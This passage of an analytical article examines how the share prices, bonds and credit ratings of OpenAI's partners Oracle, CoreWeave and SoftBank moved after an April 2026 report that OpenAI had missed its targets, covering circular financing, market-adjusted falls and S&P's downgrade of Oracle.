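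The missing weights could greatly change the basket's return. By early December 2025, Broadcom was up 68% for the year, Celestica 252%, and Lumentum more than 200%. A basket with equal amounts of the three would have gained over 170%. Weighting by company size would have brought the gain much closer to 68%, because Broadcom is far bigger than the other two. Part of the gap between OpenAI's partners and Alphabet's could therefore come from large gains at small companies.

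The comparison also can't show that a link to OpenAI caused the weaker performance. Oracle and CoreWeave have heavy debts that would have worried investors whoever the customer was. Broadcom has a deal with OpenAI too, so the two groups overlap. And by December 2025, OpenAI's partners had still gained more over the year than the Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies, which was up 22%. The timing is stronger evidence than the size of the gap, since OpenAI's partners stopped gaining ground just as investors began to doubt OpenAI.

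### Circular financing

In November 2025 Michael Burry, the investor known for predicting the 2008 financial crisis, called OpenAI the "linchpin" of circular financing in AI. Critics like Burry object that OpenAI's partners give it money, which it then spends on their products. This makes the partners' sales look like independent demand, although the partners have partly paid for those sales themselves.

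Nvidia's plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI shows how this could work. The plan covered 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, so it came to $10 billion a gigawatt. For one gigawatt, the money could go around like this:

1. Nvidia buys $10 billion of OpenAI's shares.
2. OpenAI pays the $10 billion to Oracle for computing power.
3. Oracle uses it to pay for the Nvidia chips in its data centers.

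Nvidia would get its $10 billion back as revenue and still own the OpenAI shares. (In practice Oracle buys the chips before OpenAI pays, so it would borrow for step 3 and repay the loan after step 2.) But a gigawatt of computing capacity costs around $50 billion, so Nvidia's money would have covered at most a fifth of it. The rest would have had to come from OpenAI's customers, other investors or lenders.

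The plan never went ahead at that size. In early February 2026 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said the $100 billion was "never a commitment" and that Nvidia would decide on its investments in stages. According to Hindustan Times, by April Nvidia was still one of OpenAI's biggest financial backers and supplied many of its chips, so money could still circulate this way on a smaller scale.

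Defenders of these deals reply that suppliers have long financed their customers. Carmakers, for example, lend to people who buy their cars, and that doesn't make the demand for cars fake. The arrangement works as long as the customer can eventually pay out of its own income. But in the late 1990s, makers of telecoms equipment lent heavily to young phone and internet companies, and lost a lot of money when many of those customers went bankrupt.

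The defenders also argue that demand for AI is real, and that Oracle and AMD could sell to others if OpenAI dropped out. OpenAI's finances give the defenders some support. In 2025 it had about $13 billion of revenue and burned another $8 billion, so customers covered roughly 60% of its cash spending. Much of the rest came from SoftBank, which sells OpenAI very little. Most of the money reaching OpenAI's suppliers therefore did not come from the suppliers themselves.

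The critics have a stronger argument about risk. For 2026 OpenAI forecast $30 billion of revenue and $25 billion of cash burn, which would reduce the share of its spending covered by customers to about 55% and make it more dependent on investors. If OpenAI gets into trouble, an investor that is also a supplier loses sales and its stake falls in value. Trouble at OpenAI can also hurt companies that haven't invested in it. If Nvidia invests less, OpenAI has less money to pay Oracle, which is why Oracle felt it had to reassure investors in February.

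### The eve of the April report

In late April 2026 investors were still enthusiastic about AI in general. The Nasdaq composite closed at a record on 27 April, hours before the Journal published the April report, and the main index of American chipmakers had reached a record the week before. OpenAI's latest model, ChatGPT 5.5, was popular with many heavy users.

Oracle's shares and bonds, however, were still well below their highs. Its shares closed at about $173 on 27 April, judging by the price Reuters gave for the following morning. That was 8% higher than on 2 February, but half their September peak.

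## 27 and 28 April 2026: the report, the falls and the dispute over them

The Journal published the April report at about 9 p.m. on Monday 27 April in New York, which was 10 a.m. on Tuesday in Tokyo. SoftBank's shareholders got the news during the trading day, while Oracle's and CoreWeave's had the night to consider it before the US market opened.

### What the Journal reported

The Journal reported that OpenAI had missed its own targets for new users and revenue, and that some of its leaders doubted whether it could support its spending on data centers. These claims are in the article's opening paragraphs, which also appear in Climateer Investing's *OpenAI Misses Key Revenue, User Targets in High-Stakes Sprint Toward IPO* (2026). The Journal attributed the details to unnamed people familiar with the matter.

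ChatGPT had not reached a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, and OpenAI still hadn't announced doing so by late April, according to Bisnow's *OpenAI's Slowing Growth Triggers Wall Street Data Center Jitters*. ChatGPT also missed its 2025 revenue target, after Google's Gemini took market share late in the year. In early 2026 OpenAI missed several monthly revenue targets as it lost ground to Anthropic in coding tools and among business customers, according to Reuters. It also struggled to keep subscribers.

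The worst news for OpenAI's suppliers was that some of its own leaders had doubts about its spending on computing. Friar, the finance chief, had told colleagues she was worried that OpenAI might be unable to pay for future computing contracts if revenue didn't grow fast enough. Board directors had been examining the data center deals more closely and questioned Altman's efforts to secure even more computing power while growth was slowing. Friar and other executives were trying to control costs, and sometimes clashed with Altman as a result. She also had doubts about listing OpenAI's shares in 2026, because the company didn't yet meet the reporting standards for public companies, according to Realtid's *OpenAI missar viktigt mål inför börsnotering*.

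The Journal did not report that OpenAI had cancelled or cut any contract. It was also unclear how serious the misses were. According to Roytburg (2026), in *OpenAI’s bad week misses the point, says tech analyst Gene Munster*, Munster pointed out that OpenAI might have missed its real projections or only more ambitious "stretch" targets, and that nobody outside the company knew by how much. Missing a stretch target by 2% would be much less serious than missing a budget by 20%.

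Friar's reported worry is ambiguous as well. "Future computing contracts" could mean contracts OpenAI hadn't signed yet. In that case Oracle might miss out on new orders, but its $300 billion would be no less safe than before. Or it could mean future payments under contracts OpenAI had already signed, which is how Bisnow read it. The first reading is closer to the Journal's wording. But the two are hard to separate, since a company that can't afford new contracts probably has little money to spare after paying for its existing ones.

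Some of this was already known. OpenAI's user numbers had been public since February, and by 8 April The Information had reported that revenue growth was slowing, according to Semafor's *View*, which also mentions Friar's reservations about a listing. The main new information for investors was the monthly misses, Friar's worry about paying for computing power and the board's questions.

### From Tokyo to New York

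SoftBank's shares fell as much as 11% during the day and closed down 9.9%, their worst day since November. By then it was the middle of the night in New York. American shares trade well before the stock exchange opens at 9:30 a.m., but few people take part, so small orders can move prices a lot. In this early trading, Oracle and CoreWeave were each down about 3% at first and about 5.5% by 6:45 a.m., according to Sherwood News' *Technology stocks suffer after WSJ reports that OpenAI has missed key revenue*. They then fell further.

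| | Before the opening | Morning | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | −7.7% ($159.80) | −3.4% ($167.30) | −4.05% ($165.96) |
| CoreWeave | −7.4% ($103.74) | −2.8% | −5.8% ($105.53) |
| SoftBank (Tokyo) | – | as low as −11% during the day | −9.9% |

Oracle's premarket price is from Dikshit's Reuters report, and CoreWeave's is from Global News' *AI stocks tumble following report over OpenAI’s growth targets*. The morning figures are from a later Reuters report in the Malaysian newspaper The Star. The American closing prices are from 許's article on the Taiwanese financial news site 鉅亨網, *OpenAI成長放緩引爆科技股拋售 甲骨文、CoreWeave領跌 AI概念股遭全面修正*.

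Many articles reported share price falls from before the market opened as the day's result. The Next Web's *OpenAI called the growth report clickbait*, for example, has Oracle down 7.7% and CoreWeave down 7.4%, while Oninvest has 6.7% and 8%. The difference is large for Oracle, which lost about $20 billion of market value by the close, compared with the roughly $37 billion that a 7.7% fall would have meant.

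Oracle and CoreWeave shares recovered much of their early losses once the exchange opened, then slipped again. CoreWeave's loss roughly doubled between the morning and the close, so investors were still selling after a full day to read the news.

### How much of the falls was due to OpenAI

The whole market fell that day, so the partners' shares would probably have dropped a little even without the April report. A simple correction for this is the *market-adjusted fall*, which is the fall in the share price minus the fall in the market index, both in percent.

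| | Fall | Index | Change in index | Market-adjusted fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 4.05% | Nasdaq composite | −0.9% | about 3.2 points |
| CoreWeave | 5.8% | Nasdaq composite | −0.9% | about 4.9 points |
| SoftBank | 9.9% | Nikkei 225 | −1.0% | about 8.8 points |
| SoftBank | 9.9% | Topix | +1.0% | about 10.9 points |

SoftBank appears twice because Tokyo's two main indexes moved in opposite directions, according to Sharecast News' *Asia report* (2026). SoftBank and a few other technology companies count for a lot in the narrower Nikkei 225, so SoftBank's fall pulled that index down. The Topix, which rose, covers far more companies and is the better guide to the Japanese market as a whole.

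Other technology shares also fell in Tokyo that day. Advantest, which makes chip-testing equipment, fell around 5% despite strong earnings, and Tokyo Electron fell 4.1%, according to Trading Economics' *Japan’s Nikkei Falls on Hawkish BOJ Hold* (2026). SoftBank fell nearly 6 percentage points more than Tokyo Electron. That gap is probably a better estimate of how much investors singled SoftBank out than its full fall, although the April report may have hurt Tokyo Electron too.

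The American figures have the same problem. Bad news about OpenAI was one reason the Nasdaq fell, so subtracting the index's whole fall also removes some of the effect of that news. But Oracle and CoreWeave usually swing more than the market. If CoreWeave normally falls 2% when the Nasdaq falls 1%, the market's fall would account for 1.8 points of CoreWeave's, leaving about 4 to explain. The choice of index matters less. Using Estrada's figure for the Nasdaq 100, a fall of about 1.5%, leaves about 2.5 points for Oracle and 4.3 for CoreWeave.

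Investors had plenty of other news to consider on 28 April. Brent crude oil rose to $111.26 a barrel, its highest close since the ceasefire between the United States and Iran, and the United Arab Emirates decided to leave OPEC, the oil exporters' group. The Bank of Japan kept interest rates at 0.75%, but three of its nine board members wanted to raise them. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta were due to publish results the next day, and some investors may have preferred to hold fewer AI shares until then.

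None of this explains why OpenAI's partners did so much worse than other companies. Hindustan Times reported that energy shares in the S&P 500 rose 1.7%, the software companies Adobe, Salesforce and ServiceNow gained, and the Dow Jones Industrial Average barely moved.

The April report very likely caused most of the market-adjusted falls, because it was the only big surprise about OpenAI between Monday's close and Tuesday's opening. Two other events also concerned OpenAI directly, and subtracting an index's change can't remove their effect. A jury trial of Elon Musk's $130 billion case against Altman was just starting in Oakland, but investors had known it was coming. OpenAI had also announced its new agreement with Microsoft on Monday, but the Nasdaq closed at a record that day.

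Investors also sold shares in chipmakers. Arm fell 8%, Broadcom 4.4%, AMD 3.4% and Nvidia 1.6%. Arm's fall reduced the value of SoftBank's stake of about 90% in the company, but it came after the Tokyo market had closed, so SoftBank's shareholders could at most have anticipated it.

### Lenders were calmer

The price of insuring Oracle's debt for five years rose by up to 7 basis points to about 177, its highest since 7 April, according to Treasury & Risk (2026).

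Dividing the yearly price of the insurance by the share of their money that lenders would lose in a default gives a rough yearly chance of default. If they would lose 60%, a price of 1.70% implies a chance of about 2.8%, and 1.77% implies just under 3%. The true risk is lower, because sellers of the insurance want a profit for taking it on. Lenders saw Oracle as only slightly more likely to default than the day before, although they had already become much more nervous since December, when the price reached about 1.41%.

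CoreWeave's bonds fell further, with a note due in 2031 dropping to a record low of 98.63 cents on the dollar. CoreWeave had first sold the note at face value that month, and investors who bought in a second sale at 102 cents were down about 3%. SoftBank's bonds were also among the day's biggest fallers in the junk market. A $14 billion bond for the Michigan data center that Oracle will use for OpenAI hardly moved.

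Shareholders reacted more strongly than lenders, which makes sense because Oracle could lose a lot of expected profit from OpenAI and still repay its bonds. Bloomberg Intelligence called Oracle "the most exposed in terms of risk to its financial goals", which is a warning about growth and profit rather than bankruptcy.

### What the companies replied

OpenAI called the article "prime clickbait" and said its business was "firing on all cylinders", according to Capital Brief. Altman and Friar said they were "totally aligned on buying as much compute as we can". Steve Sharpe, a spokesman, said the enterprise business was in its best position ever. OpenAI also argued that computing power made its products better, and it had told investors that buying so much of it early had given it an edge over Anthropic, according to 段, in *OpenAI反駁成長疑慮！稱需求強勁、業務持續擴張*.

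These replies dispute the mood and the disagreement at the top. They don't deny that OpenAI missed its targets.

Two days later, Friar came closer to conceding the point in an interview with Bloomberg. She said OpenAI felt it was ahead of plan and that demand was rising "vertically", but acknowledged that it had ambitious internal targets, which might differ from the ones it gave to outsiders, according to 黃, in *OpenAI財務長︰公司產品需求「垂直上升」 算力不足成主要瓶頸*. She and the Journal could both be right if OpenAI was ahead of the forecast it gave investors but behind its internal targets.

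Friar also said a shortage of computing power was partly to blame where OpenAI had fallen short. If so, the misses were almost good news for Oracle and CoreWeave, because OpenAI would need their data centers even more. There was some evidence of a shortage. Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, had grown from 3 million weekly users to 4 million in two weeks, and Semafor had described both OpenAI and Anthropic as "essentially sold out" earlier in April. But Anthropic was also short of computing power and was still taking business from OpenAI. A shortage also doesn't easily explain why subscribers were leaving, unless slow service or tight usage limits drove them away.

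Oracle wrote on X that it was "incredibly excited about our partnership with OpenAI" and would keep building the capacity OpenAI needed to meet growing demand. A CoreWeave spokesperson was less enthusiastic, calling OpenAI "a terrific partner, but not our only one", according to Ferre, in *Oracle, CoreWeave back OpenAI after report says ChatGPT developer missed sales*. The spokesperson also named Meta, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google, IBM, Perplexity and the trading firm Jane Street as customers. Oracle could also have named other customers, but OpenAI probably made up more than half of its backlog, so Oracle had more reason to defend it.

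### The case that investors overreacted

Dan Ives, an analyst at Wedbush Securities, called the selling "an overreaction" and told Estrada, "We will take the other side of this bear thesis". He recommended buying Oracle. In a note that morning, Wedbush's analysts wrote that they "strongly disagree with the notion that growth is weakening", because they saw very strong demand from consumers and businesses.

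Munster, managing partner at Deepwater Asset Management, which owns a stake in OpenAI, told Roytburg, "I think this is a true story," but called the reaction to it "over-analyzing". He thought OpenAI's revenue was probably doubling every year, and that products such as Codex could sustain that pace for the next few years.

The public numbers give his estimate some support. Semafor puts OpenAI's annualized revenue at $21 billion after its growth in 2025 and about $25 billion in early April. That 19% increase took only about a quarter, though Semafor's sources treated it as a sign of much slower growth for 2026. Growing 19% every quarter would double revenue in a year, slightly less than OpenAI needed to reach its 2026 forecast of $30 billion, which was 2.3 times its 2025 revenue.

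Munster also said that OpenAI's computing contracts depend on its growth rate. If OpenAI can take less capacity when it grows more slowly, its bills would be smaller, which would reassure its owners. But Oracle would then carry the risk, and it has already signed leases for the buildings. No public document shows whether Oracle's contract works this way.

Allan Small, an investment adviser, told Reuters that the news didn't mean the industry was slowing down, and that "perhaps there's just more competition". For Oracle and CoreWeave, this is the argument that matters most, because if he is right, OpenAI's rivals would need the computing power instead, and the two companies could rent it to them.

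Investors didn't trade as if they fully believed this. If customers were only moving from OpenAI to its rivals, shares in companies that supply them all shouldn't have fallen. Yet the main index of American chipmakers was down 3.2%. Before the market opened, shares in other data center companies, such as Nebius and IREN, were also falling sharply. So were shares in Lumentum, which had gained from its ties to Google. Many of these shares had recently risen on signs of strong demand from Anthropic, so some investors may just have been taking profits. Todd Schoenberger, chief investment officer at CrossCheck Management, said that selling in one AI company often spreads to the others "regardless of whether it's warranted or not".

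### The case that the fear was reasonable

Adam Crisafulli of the research firm Vital Knowledge said the news raised questions about whether OpenAI could "fulfill its massive infrastructure obligations", according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Row Hits Chip Stocks*. Heath Terry at Citi said that with a number like the $1.5 trillion some OpenAI executives had talked about, "investors are going to focus on the risk and what can go wrong".

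The Next Web argued that OpenAI had committed to its spending by contract but could only hope for the revenue. To get from $25 billion of annualized revenue to its forecast of $280 billion in 2030, OpenAI would have to grow about 83% a year for four years. Even at 50% a year, its revenue would reach only about $127 billion in 2030, slightly more than the $120 billion a year it planned to spend on computing power alone.

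The contract assumes that OpenAI will keep growing extremely fast for years, so even a small miss can matter a lot to Oracle's investors if it lowers their estimate of that growth, even if they don't believe OpenAI is failing. Munster's evidence that revenue was doubling doesn't settle whether the growth will last long enough, since the largest payments to Oracle were still years away.

Dan Morgan, a portfolio manager at Synovus Trust, belongs less clearly to this camp. "The ice is really thin," he told the Journal, adding that any evidence that increased doubts about OpenAI or Anthropic would cause selling. But he was describing how nervous other investors were. His firm owned shares in Oracle, Broadcom and AMD, and he hadn't sold any that day, which was closer to Ives's advice. He also didn't think the worry was widespread, because IBM, Intel and Texas Instruments had just reported strong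 earnings.

Munster agreed with the skeptics that the misses were real, and none of the skeptics predicted that OpenAI would stop paying its suppliers. The two sides disagreed about how much those suppliers would lose if it stopped.

### Could someone else rent the capacity?

A rough calculation shows why this question matters so much. Oracle's market-adjusted fall was worth about $15 billion. Suppose investors were worried only that OpenAI would pay nothing at all under its contract. The fall in Oracle's value should then be

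*increase in the chance of non-payment × value of the contract × (1 − share of the payments that other customers would replace)*

Oracle's contract is worth $300 billion. If Oracle could replace none of that money, a 5-percentage-point increase in the chance of non-payment would justify the whole fall, because 5% of $300 billion is $15 billion. If Oracle could replace half of it, the increase would have to be 10 points. The table shows the same calculation for CoreWeave, using contracts of $22.4 billion and a market-adjusted fall of about $3 billion.

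| Share of payments that other customers would replace | Increase needed to justify Oracle's fall | Increase needed to justify CoreWeave's fall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 points | 13 points |
| Half | 10 points | 27 points |
| 80% | 25 points | 67 points |

These figures are on the low side because the calculation assumes that the suppliers couldn't save any costs if OpenAI left, and it ignores tax and the years they would wait for the money. Allowing for any of these would make the loss smaller, so the chance of non-payment would have to rise even more.

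By late April there were two good examples of what happens when OpenAI doesn't want a site. The first was the expansion at Abilene. O'Brien describes Microsoft's part of the site as two new buildings and a 900-megawatt power plant, next to the campus that the developer, Crusoe, is building for OpenAI and Oracle. Crusoe announced the deal with Microsoft only three weeks after Bloomberg reported that Oracle and OpenAI had dropped the expansion, although OpenAI had turned it down some weeks before the report.

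The second was in Narvik, Norway. OpenAI had wanted about half of the cloud company Nscale's 230-megawatt site, according to Quartz (2026), but the two never signed a deal. On 14 April, Nscale (2026) announced that it would supply Microsoft with more than 30,000 additional Nvidia chips there in 2027. This deal is closer to Oracle's business than the Abilene one is, because Microsoft is renting chips as well as space, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026).

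Both examples support Ives and Small. A rich company took the space quickly, and replacing OpenAI with Microsoft as a tenant would make almost any landlord safer, even at a somewhat lower rent.

But nobody was paying for an empty building at either site. The first new building at Abilene wasn't due until mid-2027, according to Day's *Microsoft will lease Crusoe's 900 MW data center in Abilene, Texas*, so Crusoe had more than a year before it needed a tenant to move in. Oracle was in a weaker position. On 9 March it said it had completed the leasing for its 4.5-gigawatt commitment to OpenAI, according to Tom's Hardware. If OpenAI left, Oracle would have to find a new customer while paying rent to its landlords. But finished data centers with working chips should be easier to rent out during a shortage than buildings that won't open for a year.

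The two sites also total only about 1 gigawatt, less than a quarter of what Oracle was building for OpenAI. Microsoft took both but might not have wanted another 3.5 gigawatts.

OpenAI may still use the capacity in Norway. It said it was seeking access to Narvik through Microsoft's cloud service, as part of the $250 billion it had already promised to spend on that service, according to Particle News' *Microsoft Secures Norway AI Data Center Capacity After OpenAI Pullback*. That would be good for Nscale, because Microsoft would bear the risk that OpenAI won't pay. But Microsoft's deal doesn't show that Nscale could have filled the site if OpenAI had run out of money.

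Price is the hardest part to judge, and O'Brien gives no rent for the Abilene deal. At the gross margins Oracle expected, a new customer could pay about a third less than OpenAI before Oracle began to lose money, not counting interest. Oracle would also lose about $1.1 billion in revenue for each month that a gigawatt stood empty, because its contract works out at about $13 billion a year for each gigawatt ($300 billion divided by five years and 4.5 gigawatts).

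A new customer may also not want Oracle's chips. Microsoft will own the chips itself at Abilene, according to Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* (2026), a July estimate. A customer like that would solve Oracle's lease problem but leave the company with equipment it had borrowed money to buy.

On the evidence available in April, it seems reasonable to guess that Oracle could have replaced at least half of OpenAI's payments if OpenAI had lost out to its rivals, and a good deal less if demand for AI had dropped everywhere. The April report pointed mainly to OpenAI losing out to rivals. If Oracle could have replaced half the payments, the fall in its shares was justified only if the chance that OpenAI would pay it nothing rose by 10 percentage points overnight. That rise seems too large for news of some missed targets and a worried finance chief, especially as OpenAI had just raised $122 billion.

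Fear of non-payment was probably only part of the reason the shares fell, though. Higher borrowing costs can't have added much, since even an extra 0.07 percentage points on all of Oracle's $134.6 billion of borrowings would be just $94 million a year. A better explanation is that investors had been counting on OpenAI to use everything it had ordered and then order more. If OpenAI grew more slowly, it could pay every bill and still disappoint them. Ives had a good case that investors were too afraid of a default, but some fall in Oracle's shares could still have been justified.

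CoreWeave's fall is harder to explain by OpenAI's contracts alone. Even if CoreWeave could replace none of the money, the chance of non-payment would have had to rise by 13 percentage points to account for the fall. CoreWeave was better placed than Oracle to find new customers, because it had less capacity to fill and already supplied Anthropic and Google, the two companies that were winning business from OpenAI. Its heavy debt more likely explains the size of the fall. CoreWeave had to keep borrowing to build for all its customers, and on 28 April its bondholders were selling too.

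## May to September 2026: the shares recover, then part ways

CoreWeave's shares recovered from the April report in one day. They closed at $112.06 on 27 April, $105.53 on 28 April and $114.19 on 29 April, according to Twelve Data. On 6 May they reached $138.25, their high for the year.

Oracle's shares took a little longer to recover. According to Barchart, they fell to $161.39 by the end of April, then rose 6.5% to $171.83 on 1 May. That was about a dollar below their level before the report. By mid-May they had traded above $200, according to StatMuse. Their highest close was $248.15, according to Equibles' *ORCL · Oracle Corp*. Equibles doesn't give the date, but Oracle's prices before and after suggest it was in early June. SoftBank's shares set a record in June.

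By late September Oracle and CoreWeave had lost all of these gains and more.

| | 27 April | Highest close | Late September | Change since 27 April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | about $173 | $248.15 | $139.54 | −19% |
| CoreWeave | $112.06 | $137.98 | $85.07 | −24% |

Dan Ives had called the April selling an overreaction and recommended Oracle. An investor who bought it at the close on 28 April would have been up about 50% at the peak and down 16% by 24 September. The September prices are from Google Finance for 24 September and Investing.com's *CoreWeave Inc (CRWV)* for 28 September.

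### What lifted the shares

Very little of the good news that spring was about OpenAI's ability to pay. CoreWeave's shares had already recovered when Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, spoke to Bloomberg on 30 April. She said OpenAI was "beating our plan at the highest level" but wouldn't claim that it had hit every target, and the company declined to give revenue figures, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI CFO Sees ‘Vertical Wall of Demand’ for Products* (2026). She also said OpenAI needed more data center capacity, according to Oninvest, but that didn't show it could pay for more. Oracle and CoreWeave both rose more than 6% the next day, so the interview may have helped.

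In May, The Information's *OpenAI Generated Nearly $6 Billion in Revenue in First Quarter* gave investors a firmer figure. It roughly matched the $2 billion a month that OpenAI had announced in March, which showed that revenue wasn't collapsing but not that growth had sped up. On 20 May The Information also reported that OpenAI was preparing to file for a stock market listing within weeks. A listing would let OpenAI raise money from many more investors, which would reduce the risk to its suppliers.

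The same evening, Nvidia forecast that its sales would grow 95% in the current quarter. By lunchtime the next day, CoreWeave's shares were up more than 5%. It's impossible to tell which piece of news was responsible. Oracle's shares were well above their April level before either came out.

SoftBank's record probably had more to do with Arm than with OpenAI, whose price in SoftBank's books didn't change between March and June.

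### CoreWeave's results

CoreWeave's shares stopped recovering after it reported first-quarter results on 7 May. Revenue had more than doubled to $2.08 billion, according to Feedbagel's *CoreWeave*, and the company had added a record amount to its backlog. But it forecast second-quarter revenue of $2.45 billion to $2.6 billion, below the $2.7 billion that analysts had expected, according to Futurum Group's *CoreWeave Q1 FY 2026*. The next day its shares fell 11.4%, about twice as much as on 28 April. By 20 May they had dropped to $101.28, lower than on 28 April.

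A forecast 4% to 9% below expectations therefore hurt CoreWeave's shares more than the April report did. Investors also worried about the company's spending plans, according to Barchart's *Coreweave Inc Cl A (CRWV)*. They had large gains to protect, since the shares had risen almost 80% that year before the results, according to Ubirata Online (2026).

The record orders didn't make up for the weak forecast because most of the money from them would come later. CoreWeave (2026) told analysts that the new contracts would mostly contribute to its 2027 targets. Until then it had to pay for the chips and buildings, and it already owed almost $25 billion at the end of March.

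CoreWeave's second quarter was better for profit than for new business. Its adjusted operating margin, the share of revenue left after most running costs, rose from 1% to 5%, according to Equibles. Its backlog grew by less than 5%.

### Why good results hurt Oracle

On 10 June Oracle reported quarterly revenue of $19.18 billion, up 21%, and adjusted earnings of $2.03 a share, beating analysts' forecasts of $19.10 billion and $1.96. Oracle also raised its profit forecast for the coming year, but its shares fell 9% in late trading, according to Wheatley's *Oracle's AI investments spook investors despite impressive earnings and revenue beats* (2026).

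The problem was the cost of future growth, for which Oracle planned to raise another $40 billion. Only about $20 billion of that was new, because the rest was the share sale it had announced in February. But Oracle had also said in February that it didn't expect to sell more bonds in 2026, so some investors probably thought the heaviest borrowing was over.

Oracle's capital expenditure was $55.7 billion in the year to May, and its free cash flow was minus $23.7 billion. According to Ranganathan, in *Analysis-Oracle Corp goes for high-stakes ratings gamble in AI strategy*, Oracle now expected to spend up to $95 billion in the following year, with customers covering up to $25 billion. Oracle would have to cover the other $70 billion, a quarter more than its total capital expenditure the year before.

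Oracle left its revenue forecast for that year unchanged at $90 billion, so shareholders faced much higher spending with no extra revenue until later. Hilary Maxson, Oracle's finance chief, warned that gross margins "will step down" during the year because new data centers take time to reach their full contract revenue, according to International Business Times' *Oracle Shares Surge Nearly 6%*. The quarter was good overall, but cloud revenue of $9.91 billion was slightly below estimates. Investors had reacted in much the same way to Oracle's results in December.

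Oracle's shares were at about $190 on 16 June, judging by Twelve Data's prices for its London trading, still 10% above their level before the April report. They had fallen another 24% by 9 July. Ranganathan attributes the fall to Oracle's June disclosures about its negative cash flow, capital expenditure and roughly $260 billion of data center leases. The higher spending forecast was new, but the leases can't have been much of a surprise, because they had already totaled about $262 billion in February.

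### S&P's downgrade

On 9 July the rating agency S&P cut Oracle from BBB to BBB-, the lowest investment-grade rating. It had given Oracle a negative outlook a year earlier, and now admitted it had "underestimated the scale of the investments required", according to PPC Land. The table shows how S&P's forecasts for the year to May 2027 changed.

| | Earlier forecast | Forecast in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
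| Capital expenditure | $60bn | $90bn–$95bn |
| Free cash flow | −$24bn | almost −$42bn |
| Debt divided by yearly earnings | 4.8 | about 4.5 |

The earnings in the last row are before interest, tax and depreciation. S&P's limit for a BBB rating was 4, which Oracle exceeded in both forecasts. The ratio improved partly because Oracle was raising money by selling shares, which adds no debt.

S&P can't have added all $260 billion of Oracle's future leases to the debt in this ratio, although PPC Land describes it as adding them to Oracle's debt. Oracle's reported debt of $129.5 billion was 4.3 times its earnings, so its earnings were about $30 billion. Another $260 billion of debt would raise the ratio to about 13. S&P probably counts the leases as they begin.

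S&P attributed most of the extra spending to more expensive components and new contracts, so Oracle's rating suffered partly because it was winning more business than it could comfortably pay for. S&P also thought Oracle's business was becoming riskier. Renting out computing power brought in 27% of Oracle's revenue in the year to May 2026, and S&P expected that share to reach almost 60% two years later. Oracle's older software business needs far less money upfront, and its customers rarely leave.

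The Decoder's *S&P Global sees OpenAI as a "key credit risk" for Oracle* reports that S&P estimated OpenAI accounted for about half of Oracle's $638 billion backlog, which is consistent with a contract of about $300 billion. S&P's estimate is somewhat more credible because rating agencies often see information that companies don't publish.

S&P thought OpenAI could keep paying only if the AI boom continued and its models remained among the best. If OpenAI stopped paying, Oracle might be stuck with leases or have to find new tenants on worse terms. S&P also saw more competition for those tenants, because SpaceX had begun renting computing power to Anthropic and Alphabet, and Meta might start renting it out too. This weakens the argument from April that Oracle could easily replace OpenAI. Amazon, Google and Microsoft can use spare capacity for their own products, whereas Oracle depends more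 on outside customers.

S&P was not predicting that OpenAI would default. It considered demand strong and gave Oracle a stable outlook, meaning it didn't expect to change the rating again soon. It expected Oracle's free cash flow to turn positive by 2029. S&P did not list OpenAI's missed targets, which had hurt its partners' shares in April, among its reasons for the downgrade.

Shareholders hardly reacted at first. Oracle's shares rose 2.7% to $143.72 on the day of S&P's downgrade and lost about as much the next day, according to Schmal's *Oracle-Aktie nach Rating-Klatsche im Minus* (2026). A week later, on 16 July, they fell nearly 6% to $124.21, half their peak, as bond investors demanded yields close to those on junk debt, according to The Next Web's *Oracle is one notch above junk after S&P downgrade* (2026). The shares had already lost more than 40% before S&P acted, although TradingKey's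 *Oracle Shares Fall 4% to One-Year Low* calls the downgrade the "direct trigger" for their collapse.

The lower share price also meant that Oracle's fundraising would dilute existing shareholders more. To raise $20 billion, Oracle would have to issue about 161 million shares at $124 each, compared with about 81 million at $248.

### What one more step down would mean

Another cut by S&P would take Oracle's rating to junk. Andrew Chang, the S&P analyst, told Ranganathan that this could happen if debt stayed above 4.5 times earnings. He expected the ratio to peak at 4.4. With the same debt, earnings only 3% below his forecast would push it above 4.5, although S&P would act only if it expected the ratio to stay there. S&P might also cut the rating if it stopped expecting cash flow to turn positive by 2029, or became more pessimistic about the AI industry.

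The first effect on Oracle would be on its interest costs. The rates on a $10 billion credit line and the terms of the $14 billion of debt for the Michigan data center depend on its credit rating. If interest rates on both rose by one percentage point and Oracle bore the cost, it would pay an extra $240 million a year, less than 0.5% of its capital expenditure in the year to May.

Losing access to lenders would be much worse, since Oracle needs to keep raising money for years. Many funds can hold only investment-grade bonds. Oracle had $117 billion of bonds in Bloomberg's main investment-grade index, more than any other non-financial company except Amazon. A downgrade to junk would force some of those funds to sell Oracle's bonds. Oracle has warned that a lower rating could also affect its short-term borrowing and the terms of its leases.

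A second cut by S&P wouldn't on its own remove Oracle from the index, because the index uses the middle rating of the three big agencies. Moody's and Fitch still rated Oracle two steps above junk. But Moody's had a negative outlook, and Fitch had said in February that it might act if debt stayed above 3.5 times earnings, or 4 times with rents included. Lindsay Tyler, a credit analyst at Morgan Stanley, thought a second agency might match S&P's rating by the end of the year. She considered a fall to junk a medium-term risk rather than an immediate one.

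Credit ratings also matter to power companies. A few weeks before the downgrade, Oracle sued Wisconsin's utility regulator over new credit requirements for data center operators, according to the Milwaukee Neighborhood News Service. Oracle is developing data centers for OpenAI in Wisconsin and other states.

Lenders had already priced in much of this. By early August, the price of insuring Oracle's debt for five years had reached 215 basis points, an 18-year high, compared with about 177 on 28 April and about 80 for its peers. That implies a yearly chance of default of about 3.6%, up from just under 3% in April. The increase since April was about five times the jump on the day of the April report.

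Oracle's shares gained about 6% on 3 August, when tensions in the Middle East eased and investors welcomed an expanded partnership with Google, but the shares remained volatile. Their low between 20 July and 24 September was $114.50. They rose after the next results came out on 10 September because cloud infrastructure revenue was growing fast, according to Wheatley (2026) in *Oracle's stock moves higher on surging cloud infrastructure revenue growth*.

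### SoftBank borrows $56.5 billion in three months

SoftBank's profits were a poor guide to its share price. In May it announced its record annual profit, most of it from OpenAI's higher valuation. Its shares set a record in June, but in August it reported a profit of only $2.17 billion for April to June (Wilkins, 2026, *SoftBank Loses $7 Billion*). OpenAI had no funding round that quarter to produce another large gain, and the rise in Arm's share price doesn't count toward SoftBank's profits.

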